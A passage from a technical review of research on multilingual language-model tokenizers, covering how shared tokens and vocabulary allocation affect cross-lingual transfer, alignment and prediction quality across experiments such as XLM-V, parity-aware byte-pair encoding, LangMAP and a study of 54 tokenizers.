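The two languages have separate vocabularies and share only a few special symbols, such as the one that stands for a missing word. This method scored an average of 67.8% on XNLI across 15 languages, including English. Separate embeddings for word positions, together with random noise during fine-tuning, raised the score to 70.0%. Models trained on both languages together scored 71.1% with separate vocabularies and 70.4% with a shared one.

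On Swahili, the refined method scored 62.5%, compared with 55.6% for a model trained jointly on all 15 languages with a shared vocabulary of 100,000 entries. Layers trained only on English could process Swahili once it had suitable embeddings. But the second step sometimes failed to find a good solution, so Artetxe and colleagues ran it three times and kept the best attempt, which slightly inflates the score.

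Question answering was harder. The average score was 61.1 when the inner layers were frozen in the second step, compared with 67.0 for joint training with separate vocabularies. Adding small trainable layers for each language raised the frozen-layer score to 66.8. In tests of models transferred from other languages to English, knowledge of word meanings also carried over better than grammar, such as subject-verb agreement. This fits the small effects that Yamaguchi and colleagues found when they froze the inner layers and tested an agreement rule.

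The bilingual models with separate vocabularies did slightly better than those with a shared vocabulary, but this does not show that sharing tokens does harm. The models with separate vocabularies had 32,000 entries for each language, while the others had 32,000 for both languages together. The extra entries could explain the difference, and Artetxe and colleagues stress the number of entries that each language can effectively use.

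### Tasks that gain from overlap and tasks that do not

By 2023 it was clear that the importance of shared tokens depends on the task. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained BERT-type models on six languages and compared ordinary tokenizers with their own, which gives every language separate tokens. For each task, they kept the trained model fixed, added a single simple layer, trained that layer in one language and tested it in another. The table shows average scores for transfer among English, Spanish and Turkish, which all use Latin letters.

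| Task | Byte-pair encoding | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 59.9 | 48.6 |
| Inference (XNLI) | 45.2 | 37.1 |
| Finding a sentence's translation | 40.7 | 28.0 |
| Parts of speech | 40.8 | 41.9 |
| Labelling grammatical relations | 27.0 | 27.8 |

Names are often spelled the same in these languages, so a shared name is good evidence that two texts refer to the same thing. Shared grammatical words can mislead. For example, "a" is an article in English and a preposition in Spanish.

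The harm to the two grammatical tasks is only about one point in this table, but across all language pairs, less overlap was associated with better scores on both (correlations of 0.40 and 0.46) and with worse scores on inference and translation search (-0.52 and -0.65). The tokenizer without overlap also gave each language less vocabulary, but this is unlikely to explain its poor transfer on inference. When training and test were in the same language, it did about as well as the others (53.0%, compared with 53.3% for byte-pair encoding).

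### Better alignment without better transfer

If transfer happens because languages have similar representations in the inner layers, making those representations more similar should improve transfer. In a 2026 paper, von Rad and colleagues tested this idea with much larger models. They trained 39 models of about a billion parameters, 23 on a single language and 16 on English plus one of German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Unlike BERT-type models, which are encoders, these models are decoders, which predict the next token. Each bilingual model was trained on 30 billion tokens, half in each language.

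Von Rad and colleagues built tokenizers of about 64,000 entries each from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. Each language gets more of the vocabulary when there are fewer languages, so the experiment varies allocation. It doesn't hold overlap constant, although Arabic and Chinese can share few tokens with English under any of the tokenizers.

To measure alignment, they fed the models sentences and their translations and recorded the representation of each sentence at every layer. A sentence counts as aligned if it and its translation are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language. The score is the proportion of sentences that are aligned.

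Better allocation raised this score substantially in layers 0 to 8 of the 16. In layers 9 to 15, the score was already high, even with the 419-language tokenizer. In the English–German models, the first layer to align 90% of sentences was layer 13 with that tokenizer, then layers 12, 11 and 10 with tokenizers covering progressively fewer languages. The trend was not entirely consistent, as Chinese alignment dropped from the five-language tokenizer to the two-language one. Limisiewicz and colleagues had found that allocation had no effect on matching sentences with their translations, but they looked only at the output layer, where this difference would not appear.

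### Measuring whether two languages store a fact together

Similar representations do not prove that a model uses the same parameters for a fact in two languages. von Rad and colleagues tested whether it does by switching off neurons, the individual units inside a layer. They chose facts that a model knew in both languages and whose answers are spelled differently, such as "Germany" and "Allemagne". For each fact, they estimated which 100 neurons contributed most to the answer in each language.

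They then switched off the neurons found with the English question and measured how far the log-probability of the correct French answer fell. This is $d_{\text{cross}}$. The fall after switching off the neurons found with the French question is $d_{\text{own}}$. Some of this damage has nothing to do with the particular fact, so they repeated both steps with neurons found for a different fact and subtracted the results, $b_{\text{cross}}$ and $b_{\text{own}}$:

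$$\text{sharing} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose that the answer loses 8 units when the French neurons are disabled and 5 when another fact's neurons are disabled instead. For the English neurons, the loss is 6 and this baseline is 4.5. The sharing score is then (6 − 4.5)/(8 − 5), or 0.5. Subtracting the baseline is essential, because disabling neurons for a different fact did far more damage than disabling random ones.

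The score for French rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language one, and the score for Arabic rose from 0.10 to 0.33. German also rose, from 0.51 to 0.61, but mainly because the damage from German's own neurons shrank. Chinese showed no clear improvement, perhaps because a fairly small set of characters already covers most Chinese text, so extra entries add less.

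Better tokenizers also make better models, which might be more aligned simply because they are better. von Rad and colleagues used a statistical model to compare 80 training checkpoints at equal quality. About three quarters of the tokenizer's effect on alignment remained, as did between half and two thirds of its effect on knowledge sharing.

### What happened to transfer

Neither improvement led to better transfer. The table gives average transfer scores, in percent, after training on about 11 billion tokens in the language that receives the transfer. A score of -0.69 means that adding the second language raised the prediction loss by 0.69%.

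| Languages used to build the tokenizer | From English into the other language | From the other language into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | -0.19 | -2.76 |
| 20 | -0.69 | -3.08 |
| 5 | -0.68 | -2.43 |
| 2 | -0.65 | -2.29 |

An F-test compared the differences between tokenizers with the variation left after accounting for the language pair. For transfer from English, the ratio was close to the value of 1 expected if the tokenizer made no difference (F(3,9) = 1.05, p = 0.42). For transfer into English it was 3.33 (p = 0.07), which is more suggestive but still inconclusive. The language pair mattered more than the tokenizer. With every tokenizer, French gained most from English, German was roughly neutral, and Arabic and Chinese lost.

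This is good evidence against a large effect of allocation on this kind of transfer, but weaker evidence about low-resource languages. All five languages have plenty of text, and there was almost no transfer from English on average, so better alignment had little to increase. Transfer scores were also higher early in training and levelled off only after 8 to 10 billion tokens in the receiving language, far more text than a low-resource language has. With four language pairs and one training run per setting, the test could also miss a difference of a few tenths of a percent.

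Transfer here is also measured by prediction loss. A French model can learn most of what it needs to predict text from French, so a fact it learned from English may barely change the average loss but still matter to someone who asks about it. von Rad and colleagues measured transfer in task accuracy, but only with the 419-language tokenizer, and the scores varied a good deal between checkpoints. It therefore remains unclear whether better allocation improves transfer on tasks.

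### When languages with different tokens do meet

Real text can link two languages in many ways, including through names, numbers and quotations. Researchers can remove these links by inventing languages. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one-layer networks on arithmetic in two languages with entirely different tokens for the numbers 0 to 112. The arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 112 + 1 = 0.

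Addition alone does not determine which numbers in one language correspond to which in the other. On a clock with five numbers, 1 + 2 = 3. Relabelling each number as its double gives 2 + 4 = 1, which is also correct on that clock. A network can therefore get every sum right in both languages without matching "one" in the first language to "one" in the second. With 113 numbers, 12,656 such relabellings keep every sum correct. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero, but leaves the other numbers ambiguous. Adding a task of choosing the larger of two numbers removes the remaining ambiguity.

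Riemenschneider and Frank measured how similar the two languages' representations of the same number were. A similarity of 1 means they point in the same direction. They also trained each network to recognise the result "zero" or "one" in one language and tested it in the other, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The figures are averages over 20 networks.

| Training | Similarity for zero | Similarity for other numbers | Accuracy for "zero" | Accuracy for "one" |
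|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | -0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and larger number | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

Transfer appeared in exactly the cases where the tasks determined which numbers correspond across the two languages. Shared layers were not enough on their own. Even the networks trained only on addition used nearly the same small set of directions for both languages, and removing the directions found in one language destroyed performance in the other. But these networks arranged the numbers differently along those directions in each language.

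Natural languages describe far richer relations than addition, which could explain why models can align them without shared tokens. Riemenschneider and Frank predict that low-resource languages will align less reliably because a small amount of text contains fewer of these relations, but they have not tested this.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) trained models of about two million parameters on two invented languages to test recall of facts such as where a person was born. The languages used the same names, cities and years, but their sentence patterns shared no tokens. All the models learned to recall facts with more than 99% accuracy in the language in which those facts appeared during training. In the other language, their accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%.

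The outcome depended on an early phase of training. Some models learned to represent the same fact similarly in both languages and could recall it in either. Others first learned to tell the languages apart and then stored the facts separately. Models were more likely to separate the languages when the language was a useful clue to the answer, as when Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often, and when the language was easy to recognise.

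Blum and colleagues tested both conditions. Recall across languages improved when they added new facts that made each answer equally common in the two languages, even if no fact appeared in both. They also varied how recognisable the languages were, using single characters as tokens. They wrote the second language's sentence patterns either in lower case, like the first language's, or in capitals. With capitals, the two languages' patterns shared no tokens, and recall across languages was worse.

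This suggests that shared tokens, besides linking particular words, may make it harder for a model to separate the languages early on. Blum and colleagues found that four recent open models gave answers more consistent with their English ones in languages that shared more tokens with English (the correlation averaged 0.69). But related languages have much else in common, so this doesn't show that shared tokens cause the consistency.

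### Why the overlap experiments disagree

Removing the shared tokens lowered Spanish XNLI accuracy by 32 points in the models of Kallini and colleagues, but by only 1.4 points in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. Existing experiments rule out some explanations for this difference, but others remain conjecture.

Allocation does not explain why Kallini and colleagues got the opposite result from Wu and colleagues, because each study split its text the same way with and without shared tokens. Distinguishing allocation from overlap does remove one apparent conflict, since von Rad and colleagues' finding that transfer hardly responds to allocation is compatible with a strong effect of overlap.

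The choice of task doesn't explain the difference either, since all three overlap experiments used XNLI after fine-tuning on English or Fake-English.

Model size is also an unlikely explanation. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* tested models without shared tokens that ranged from 4 million to 283 million parameters, and all of them scored at least 43% in Russian. Its main model is about as large as those of Kallini and colleagues, not counting embeddings. A model that is too large might be less likely to align its languages, and Philippy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a deliberately oversized model transferred less well. But the 283-million-parameter model did about as well in Russian as one less than half its size (65.4% and 65.7%).

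Philippy and colleagues also suggest, based on *When is BERT Multilingual?*, that earlier studies disagreed because overlap matters most when two languages order their words differently. Experiments support this, but it can't explain a 32-point loss in Spanish, whose word order is close to that of English.

The effect of the amount of training is harder to judge. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, found that the amount of text was crucial to transfer. According to Philippy and colleagues, that study's model transferred poorly after training on 200,000 sentences per language and much better with a million. Perhaps a model needs more training to align languages that share no tokens. However, Blum and colleagues trained some of their small models ten times as long without improving recall across languages.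 Nobody has extended the training of the models that Kallini and colleagues used, so this explanation is still conjecture.

The remaining explanation, the difference between encoders and decoders, seems the best but is also untested. Encoders use the words on both sides of a gap, and they mark missing words with a special symbol that is the same in every language. In the setup of Wu and colleagues, this symbol replaces about 12% of the tokens during training. It might serve as an anchor even when the languages have no words in common.

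Some evidence contradicts a simple division between encoders and decoders. The encoder that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained without shared words also had shared special symbols, yet it scored only 37.1% on XNLI among languages in Latin script. Their models generally scored low because they trained only one simple layer for the task, but this encoder's transfer above chance was still only about a third of what byte-pair encoding gave. Kallini and colleagues found that their decoders could align languages to some degree without shared tokens.

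Like the addition networks, those decoders may therefore have failed because their representations of the two languages had similar structures that pointed in different directions. This could be tested fairly easily by applying the rotation method of Wu and colleagues to the decoders. If rotating the Spanish representations restored accuracy, the shared layers would have learned most of what transfer needs, and the missing tokens would only have kept the two languages from lining up.

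## The view that small languages need more vocabulary of their own

A shared vocabulary can limit a model's performance in a small language, whether or not transfer depends on shared tokens, because few of the tokens may fit that language's words. XLM-R's vocabulary has about 250,000 entries for more than 100 languages. Liang, Gonen and colleagues point out in *XLM-V* (2023) that this leaves about 2,500 per language, ignoring tokens shared between languages, while China's table of standard characters lists 8,105.

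With so few entries, a tokenizer has to cut most words of a small language into fragments. This makes texts longer, and the fragments carry little meaning. *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies* (Chung, Garrette and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "lazima", a common Swahili adverb meaning "necessarily". A standard multilingual tokenizer splits it into "la" and "zima", probably because "la" is so frequent in French and Spanish. A model can learn the meaning of "lazima" directly if the word is one token, but if it is split, the model must also learn what the fragments mean in combination, and a small language has little text to learn that from.

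Researchers who hold this view therefore want to raise a small language's allocation, even if its overlap with other languages falls.

### Replacing only the tokenizer

By 2020, BERT models for a single language often outperformed mBERT in that language. They had their own tokenizers, but many had also been trained on far more text. In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020), Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish. For each language, they trained two new models on the same Wikipedia text, one with mBERT's tokenizer and one with a dedicated tokenizer. They also froze mBERT's inner layers and trained new embeddings for each tokenizer. They fine-tuned and tested every model in the same language, so the scores do not measure transfer. The table shows averages over the languages.

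| Task | New model, mBERT's tokenizer | New model, dedicated tokenizer | Original mBERT | mBERT, retrained embeddings | mBERT, dedicated tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 79.4 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| Sentiment | 90.6 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| Grammatical relations | 81.6 | 82.0 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| Finding names | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Parts of speech | 96.1 | 96.2 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.9 |

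The dedicated tokenizer did better in 38 of the 48 direct comparisons. The largest gain was in Indonesian question answering, where the score rose from 79.2 to 83.6. Rust and colleagues also stress that a dedicated tokenizer improved the original mBERT in 20 of 24 cases. But some of that improvement came from the extra training. On sentiment, retraining the embeddings with mBERT's own tokenizer accounts for 0.7 of the 0.9-point gain.

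More training text also helped. In 18 of 24 cases, the older single-language models, which were trained on more text, beat the new ones with dedicated tokenizers. All five languages have enough text for a model of their own, so the experiment shows that a poor tokenizer hurts performance, but not how a better one would affect results for a language with very little text.

### Clusters of languages and a million tokens

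A dedicated tokenizer for every language would give up the single shared list. Chung and colleagues looked for a compromise:

1. Build a separate vocabulary for each of 104 languages.
2. Describe each language by a list of ones and zeros that records which tokens its vocabulary contains.
3. Group languages with similar lists into clusters.
4. Build one vocabulary for each cluster from the text of its languages, with more entries for clusters whose languages have many different tokens.
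5. Combine the cluster vocabularies into one list, in this case of 488,000 tokens.

Compared with an ordinary vocabulary of the same size, this raised average accuracy on XNLI, the inference test, from 68.0% to 70.1%, and accuracy in Swahili from 54.1% to 56.7%. After fine-tuning in English, the score for finding names rose from 64.7 to 72.2 in Swahili and from 54.8 to 62.8 in Yoruba, but fell by 1.9 points in Spanish and 3.5 in Russian.

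Urdu gained 28.9 points on the same task, but probably for another reason. The ordinary vocabulary lacked so many pieces of the rarer scripts that the tokenizer replaced some text with an "unknown" marker. Clustering made these markers eight times rarer. Most current tokenizers can fall back on single bytes, so a gain of this kind would be unlikely today.

Eight clusters worked best. On a test of finding the passage that answers a question, eight clusters scored 71.7, compared with 69.4 for a single cluster and 69.3 for 104 clusters, one for each language. Chung and colleagues aimed to balance shared and separate tokens, and this result suggests that complete separation goes too far. However, the test does not isolate the effect of overlap, because identical strings from different clusters still become one token in the combined list.

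Liang and colleagues extended the method to a million tokens. To decide how many entries a language needs, they relied on an earlier measure, the average log-probability of its sentences:

$$\text{ALP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\log p(s_j^k)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, $s_j^k$ is the $k$-th token of sentence $j$, and $p$ is that token's share of all tokens in the language's text. Every token adds a negative number, so a vocabulary that cuts sentences into many pieces tends to score low. Developers can then give more entries to the languages whose score would rise most. For the Chinese and Japanese cluster, this raised the allocation from 28,593 entries to 102,722. The smallest languages did not benefit from the measure because the earlier work had not covered them. Liang and colleagues gave each of them 2,000 entries, then scaled that number to the size of the whole vocabulary.

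After fine-tuning in English, the resulting model, XLM-V, scored 32.1 on finding names in ten African languages, compared with 20.9 for XLM-R. On inference in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, it scored 45.4%, compared with 39.6%. On XNLI, whose languages mostly have more text, it scored only 1.1 points higher than XLM-R.

These are large gains for low-resource languages, but a better division of the vocabulary is only one possible cause. XLM-V has four times as many token embeddings as XLM-R, which adds hundreds of millions of parameters. It may also have been trained on some text in Quechua and Guaraní, the languages that gained most. Liang and colleagues describe the American languages as unseen in training, but they list these two among the languages used to build the vocabulary. In a shorter training run with a million tokens in each vocabulary, theirs beat one built by XLM-R's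 method by 1.3 points on XNLI. They did not report that comparison for the low-resource tests.

A larger vocabulary also has drawbacks. Each training step took 2.5 times as long as with a vocabulary of 250,000, and Liang and colleagues found that going beyond a million tokens could lower scores.

### One index for all translations of a word

More entries normally require more embeddings, each of which needs text to train it. Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, avoid this by letting each language have its own list of strings while all the lists point to the same embeddings. They build the lists in three steps:

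1. Train an English tokenizer with 30,522 entries, and keep those that are whole words, about two thirds of them.
2. Translate each of these words into the target language with Google Translate, and give the translation the same index (its position in the list) as the English word.
3. Train a tokenizer on the target language's Wikipedia, and use its tokens to fill the rest of the list, again up to 30,522 entries.

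The model looks up a token's embedding by its index and adds a second embedding that identifies the language. English "eat" and Hausa "ci" share the first embedding although they have no letters in common. "Burro", which means "donkey" in Spanish and "butter" in Italian, would get a different first embedding in each language. On average, 61% of the tokens in a list correspond in meaning across languages. The others share an index with unrelated tokens, and only the language embedding and the context distinguish them.

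The design both raises a language's allocation and creates overlap in tokens with similar meanings, which Kallini and colleagues found useful, so it cannot show which matters more.

Al Kautsar and Koto trained encoders on Wikipedia text in 13 low-resource languages, including Javanese, Swahili, Amharic and Twi. The average number of tokens per word (fertility) fell from 1.89 with an ordinary shared tokenizer to 1.57, close to the 1.52 of dedicated tokenizers. Across four tests of sentiment, hate speech and emotion, the average score rose from 62.2 to 63.2 with all the fine-tuning data and from 30.3 to 31.5 with 1% of it. When the fine-tuning data contained no examples in the target language, three of the four scores rose, by 0.9, 3.4 and 4.7 points, and one fell by 0.6.

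The gains are small, and the models differed in more than their tokenizers. The new model trained with twice the baseline's learning rate, and nobody has tested how much of the gain comes from the language embeddings. When Al Kautsar and Koto started from mBERT instead of from scratch, the two tokenizers gave similar scores on these tests, although the parallel one still made it easier to match sentences with their translations.

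Unfamiliar languages are a problem for this design because they have no list of their own. Al Kautsar and Koto tried five languages of Indonesia (Toba Batak, Banjarese, Buginese, Madurese and Ngaju) that were not among the 13, and had to process each with another language's list and language embedding. When they fine-tuned on all the sentiment data, the ordinary shared tokenizer did better. With 1% of the data, the parallel tokenizer did better, even when they chose the list of the geographically nearest language, but scores were low enough that this result deserves little weight. A list built for one language evidently handicaps another when there is enough data to learn the task well.

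Adding a new language properly requires a translated word list, which can be inaccurate for the languages that need it. In Javanese, Minangkabau and Sundanese, fluent speakers judged an average of 83% of sampled translations correct.

### Merging for the language with the longest text

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, change how the tokenizer chooses its merges. Instead of counting pairs in all the text together, the parity-aware version first picks the language that currently has the worst compression:

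$$\ell^{*} = \arg\min_{\ell}\; \frac{\text{amount of text in } \ell}{\text{number of tokens in } \ell}$$

Foroutan and colleagues measure this on a small set of sentences translated into every language, so the content is the same. Suppose at some stage 1,000 sentences take 40,000 tokens in English and 65,000 in Tamil, more than in any other language. The procedure then counts pairs only in Tamil training text, merges the most frequent one, and applies that merge to all languages. It keeps merging Tamil pairs until the sentences take more tokens in another language.

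The Gini coefficient measures inequality between languages and is 0 when the same content takes the same number of tokens in every language. For 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, it fell from 0.064 with ordinary merging to 0.007 with the new method, while overall compression hardly changed. A hybrid version, which makes the first half of its merges in the ordinary way, reached 0.015.

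This equalizes costs, but its effect on quality is less clear. Foroutan and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them in 22 languages. With the hybrid tokenizer, average accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in six, and most differences were smaller than the standard error. They conclude that equal costs need not harm quality. But the test could easily have missed harm or benefit in the smaller languages. In Bengali, both models scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. In Tamil, they scored 31.3% and 32.3%, compared with 31.3% for guessing.

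### One vocabulary with a different segmentation for each language

Sometimes the vocabulary already contains the right tokens, but the tokenizer does not use them. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the German word "Rathaus" (city hall), made up of "Rat" (council) and "haus" (house). A byte-pair tokenizer trained mostly on English text learns very early to merge "t" and "h". It applies that merge first, so it cannot produce "Rat + haus" even if its vocabulary contains both pieces.

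LangMAP keeps the vocabulary but estimates a separate set of token probabilities from each language's text. To segment a string, it multiplies the token probabilities in each possible segmentation, using every language's set in turn, and picks the segmentation with the highest product. The following example compares two possible segmentations of "Rathaus", using invented probabilities.

| Segmentation | German probabilities | English probabilities |
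|---|---|---|
| Rat + haus | 0.001 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00002 × 0.00001 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Ra + th + aus | 0.0005 × 0.0005 × 0.005 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

English probabilities alone would favour "Ra + th + aus", but "Rat + haus" in German has the largest of the four products, so LangMAP chooses that. The text does not need a language label.

Meister and colleagues applied the method to the tokenizers of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and fine-tuned the models on text in one language at a time. The new segmentation matched the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words much more often. In Turkish, the share of true boundaries it found rose by about 20 percentage points. But the models improved significantly at judging whether sentences are grammatical in only one of nine comparisons, Hungarian with Qwen, and that gain did not recur with Llama.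 Bits-per-byte (BPB), where lower is better, rose in every language.

This may be unfair to the method, because all of both models' earlier training used the old segmentation. Nobody has yet trained a model from scratch with LangMAP. A firmer limit is that re-segmenting text cannot add tokens the vocabulary lacks. The Qwen vocabulary has only 67 pieces in the Hindi script, so Hindi mostly has to be cut into characters.

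A simple alternative in the same experiments was to add the 16,000 most frequent missing tokens of the target language to the Qwen vocabulary before fine-tuning. This lowered BPB in all five languages, with modestly worse results in English. It also raised accuracy on the grammar test from 87.3% to 91.3% in Finnish and from 83.9% to 86.0% in Turkish, though not significantly in Hungarian, Arabic or Hindi. The new tokens helped here, where each began with the average embedding of the pieces it replaced and the fine-tuning text was mostly in the target language.

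### A test with 54 tokenizers

The largest controlled test of this view gives it only partial support. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 main tokenizers and several additional ones. The models in the main comparison have 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on about 9.2 billion tokens from the same collection of mathematics, computer code and text in 31 languages. English made up 37% of this collection and Russian 18%. Tamil, one of the smallest languages in it, made up only 17 megabytes of the 25 gigabytes. Far more Tamil text exists, so "low-resource" here refers to a language's share of this collection.

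The tokenizers learned their vocabularies from a separate sample, so the experimenters could change a language's share of that sample without changing how much of the language the model was trained on. They measured the effect in BPB on sentences translated into all 31 languages. Repeating a run with a different random seed typically changed a language's BPB by about 0.002.

In one experiment, the experimenters trained four tokenizers on samples of English alone, 6 languages, 21 languages and all 31. For each language, they compared the average BPB under the tokenizers whose samples left it out with the average under those whose samples included it. All four samples included English, so for that language they used an additional tokenizer built without English web text. Leaving a language out raised its BPB in all 31 cases, with the largest increases in Chinese (0.264) and Korean (0.088).

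Some of this damage is indirect. Without suitable tokens, a language's text takes more tokens to encode, so a model with a fixed token budget processes less of it. In the median language, the models processed 18% less text. Tokenizers that covered fewer languages also raised average BPB across all the languages. The damage tended to be greater in languages with less training text, but this tendency was not statistically significant without further adjustments.

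Including small languages did very little harm to the large ones. Moving from the 6-language tokenizer to the 31-language one lowered BPB in 30 languages, and English BPB changed by less than the difference between seeds. So far, the results are consistent with the view that small languages need vocabulary of their own.

### Larger shares made small languages worse

The next experiments gave small languages more than their proportional share of the tokenizer's sample. In each of five pairs of tokenizers, one was trained on a sample that gave equal weight to the 30 languages other than English. With equal weighting, the average BPB of the 15 smallest languages was higher in all five pairs, by 0.003 to 0.018.

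Meister and colleagues then reversed the shares, so that the languages with the least training text had the most text in the tokenizer's sample. Tamil had the largest share. They also trained these models longer, so that each processed about as much text as the reference model. The table shows how much BPB changed. The usual runs made two to three passes over the collection, and additional runs used a larger collection to avoid repetition.

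| Language | With repeated text | Without repeated text |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Hebrew | +0.072 | within 0.01 of zero |
| Korean | +0.047 | -0.009 |
| Average of all 31 | +0.026 | +0.012 |

The increase for Tamil is more than 100 times the typical difference between seeds. Two other tokenizers that assigned the same set of shares to languages at random also raised the average BPB. Every departure from proportional shares made the average worse. BPB rose significantly more for small languages than for large ones with the reversed shares and in three of the five equal-weight pairs, but not with the random shares. With the reversed shares, this difference disappeared when no text was repeated, although the increases for Tamil and Bengali remained large.

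The known bias of BPB cannot explain the result. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that even untrained models get different BPB scores with different tokenizers. The tokenizers compared here have vocabularies of equal size, and the one with reversed shares encodes Tamil in only 38% as many tokens. An untrained model would therefore score better on Tamil with that tokenizer, so the bias runs in the opposite direction from the result.

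A similar pattern appears among the 54 main tokenizers. Tokenizers that split a language into fewer tokens generally had a lower BPB in that language, except in Tamil, where those that produced more tokens tended to have a lower BPB.

Parity-aware encoding did poorly in this comparison too. Replacing ordinary byte-pair encoding with it raised the average BPB over the 31 languages by 0.020. A hybrid version, similar to the one Foroutan and colleagues tested in their models, was 0.008 better than the basic parity-aware version.

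### Too little text for the new embeddings

Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little text to train the embeddings of the added tokens. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If a token covers 10 bytes on average, 17 megabytes of Tamil contain 1.7 million tokens, or an average of 1,700 examples for each of 1,000 vocabulary entries. If the language instead gets 10,000 entries and a token covers 26 bytes on average, the same text contains about 650,000 tokens, or an average of 65 examples per entry. Because token frequencies are very uneven, many entries would have only a handful. The 17 megabytes and the ratio of 10 to 26 come from the experiment, but the other figures are invented.

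Rare tokens were hard to predict. Among long Tamil tokens of similar length, those that occurred at most 100 times in training had a loss of 1.13 bits per byte, compared with 0.54 for those that occurred more than 1,000 times. But the test sentences contained too few rare tokens to explain more than 13.6% of Tamil's increase.

The rest of the increase is spread over the vocabulary. Tokens that exist in both vocabularies, and occurred about equally often in training, take 1.61 times as many bits with the reversed shares. This comparison may exaggerate the problem, because a short token in a vocabulary full of long ones tends to occur in unusual words, which are harder to predict. Even so, rare embeddings alone can't easily explain the result.

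Meister and colleagues also tested whether the model had simply been trained on too few Tamil tokens. They changed the training mixture so that the model with reversed shares received as many tokens of each language as the reference model had. Its BPB in Tamil was still 0.181 higher than the reference model's, and 0.233 higher than that of a model trained on the same changed mixture with the reference tokenizer.

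Repetition evidently matters, since about half of the increase disappears without it. Meister and colleagues propose that long, specific tokens occur in few contexts, so a model that reads the same text several times may memorise those contexts instead of learning how the tokens are used in general. They have not isolated this effect. A shortage of text is therefore a reasonable explanation in a broad sense, but it seems to affect how the model learns Tamil as a whole.

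### Tokens for languages the model never reads

The shortage is most extreme when a model is trained on no text in a language that its vocabulary covers. Four of the 54 tokenizers were trained on the full range of languages in FineWeb2, a large multilingual web collection, while their models were still trained on the usual 31. Meister and colleagues compared each with a tokenizer that differed only in the languages it was trained on. They also measured BPB in 183 other languages that were absent from the training mixture except for stray text.

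Average BPB in those 183 languages was 0.20 to 0.42 higher with the broader vocabulary in all four comparisons. No more than 56 of them did better with it in any comparison. In the 31 trained languages the changes were much smaller, with three increases of 0.006 to 0.009 and one decrease of 0.008.

The likely reason is that the additional tokens almost never appear in the training data, so their embeddings stay close to their random starting values. Without these tokens, the tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that also occur in other languages. Those pieces fit the word badly, but the model has at least learned something about them.

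This is a strong result about using a model in a new language without further training. It does not show how well the model would learn that language later, because the experiment had no adaptation step. Universal tokenizers, which cover many more languages than a model first learns, are designed for that later training.

### When more vocabulary helps

The clearest difference between the experiments that favour more vocabulary and those that do not is how much text was available for each new token. Rust and colleagues studied languages with large Wikipedias and trained on all of that text. XLM-V was trained on 2.5 terabytes of text, about 100 times as much as the collection with 17 megabytes of Tamil. The LangMAP experiments added 16,000 tokens and fine-tuned on the language that needed them. Parallel tokenizers reduce the need for text, because sentences in 13 languages can train the same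 embedding.

The exclusion results give developers who train a model from scratch a good reason to include every training language in the tokenizer's sample. The best share for each language is less certain. Meister and colleagues recommend starting with proportional shares and testing any increase for small languages before adopting it. That seems right for models like theirs, but they used a single vocabulary size of about 128,000 entries, where more tokens for Tamil mean fewer for other languages. With a million entries, a language could gain tokens without taking them from another, and the best shares might be different. Most of their tokenizers also had only one training run. A larger model or a longer training run might make better use of the extra tokens.

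They also measured prediction, and a higher BPB does not always mean worse answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the BPB of correct multiple-choice answers into one part for giving any of the listed options and another for choosing the right one. In 49 released models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part, which does not affect accuracy. Those tests were in English, and nobody has checked whether the same holds for the Tamil results. More vocabulary could therefore improve task performance, as the evidence from XLM-V and the added Finnish and Turkish tokens suggests, even where prediction gets worse.

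Price is a separate reason to give small languages more tokens in the vocabulary. A Tamil reader who pays by the token saves money if a text takes 38% as many tokens, even if the model predicts it somewhat less well. Foroutan and colleagues designed their method mainly for this purpose, and a moderate version may be a reasonable compromise for a language with plenty of training text. For a language with only a few megabytes, the added vocabulary may considerably reduce quality unless the developer can also find more text.

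## The view that a broad vocabulary prevents over-specialisation

Over-specialisation usually starts when developers train a tokenizer only on the languages they plan to support first. The tokenizer then splits text in other languages into many small pieces, and the model learns those languages slowly. *AdaptBPE* (Liyanage and Yvon, 2026) compares this problem to overfitting, because a vocabulary is learned from training text and can fit that text too closely.

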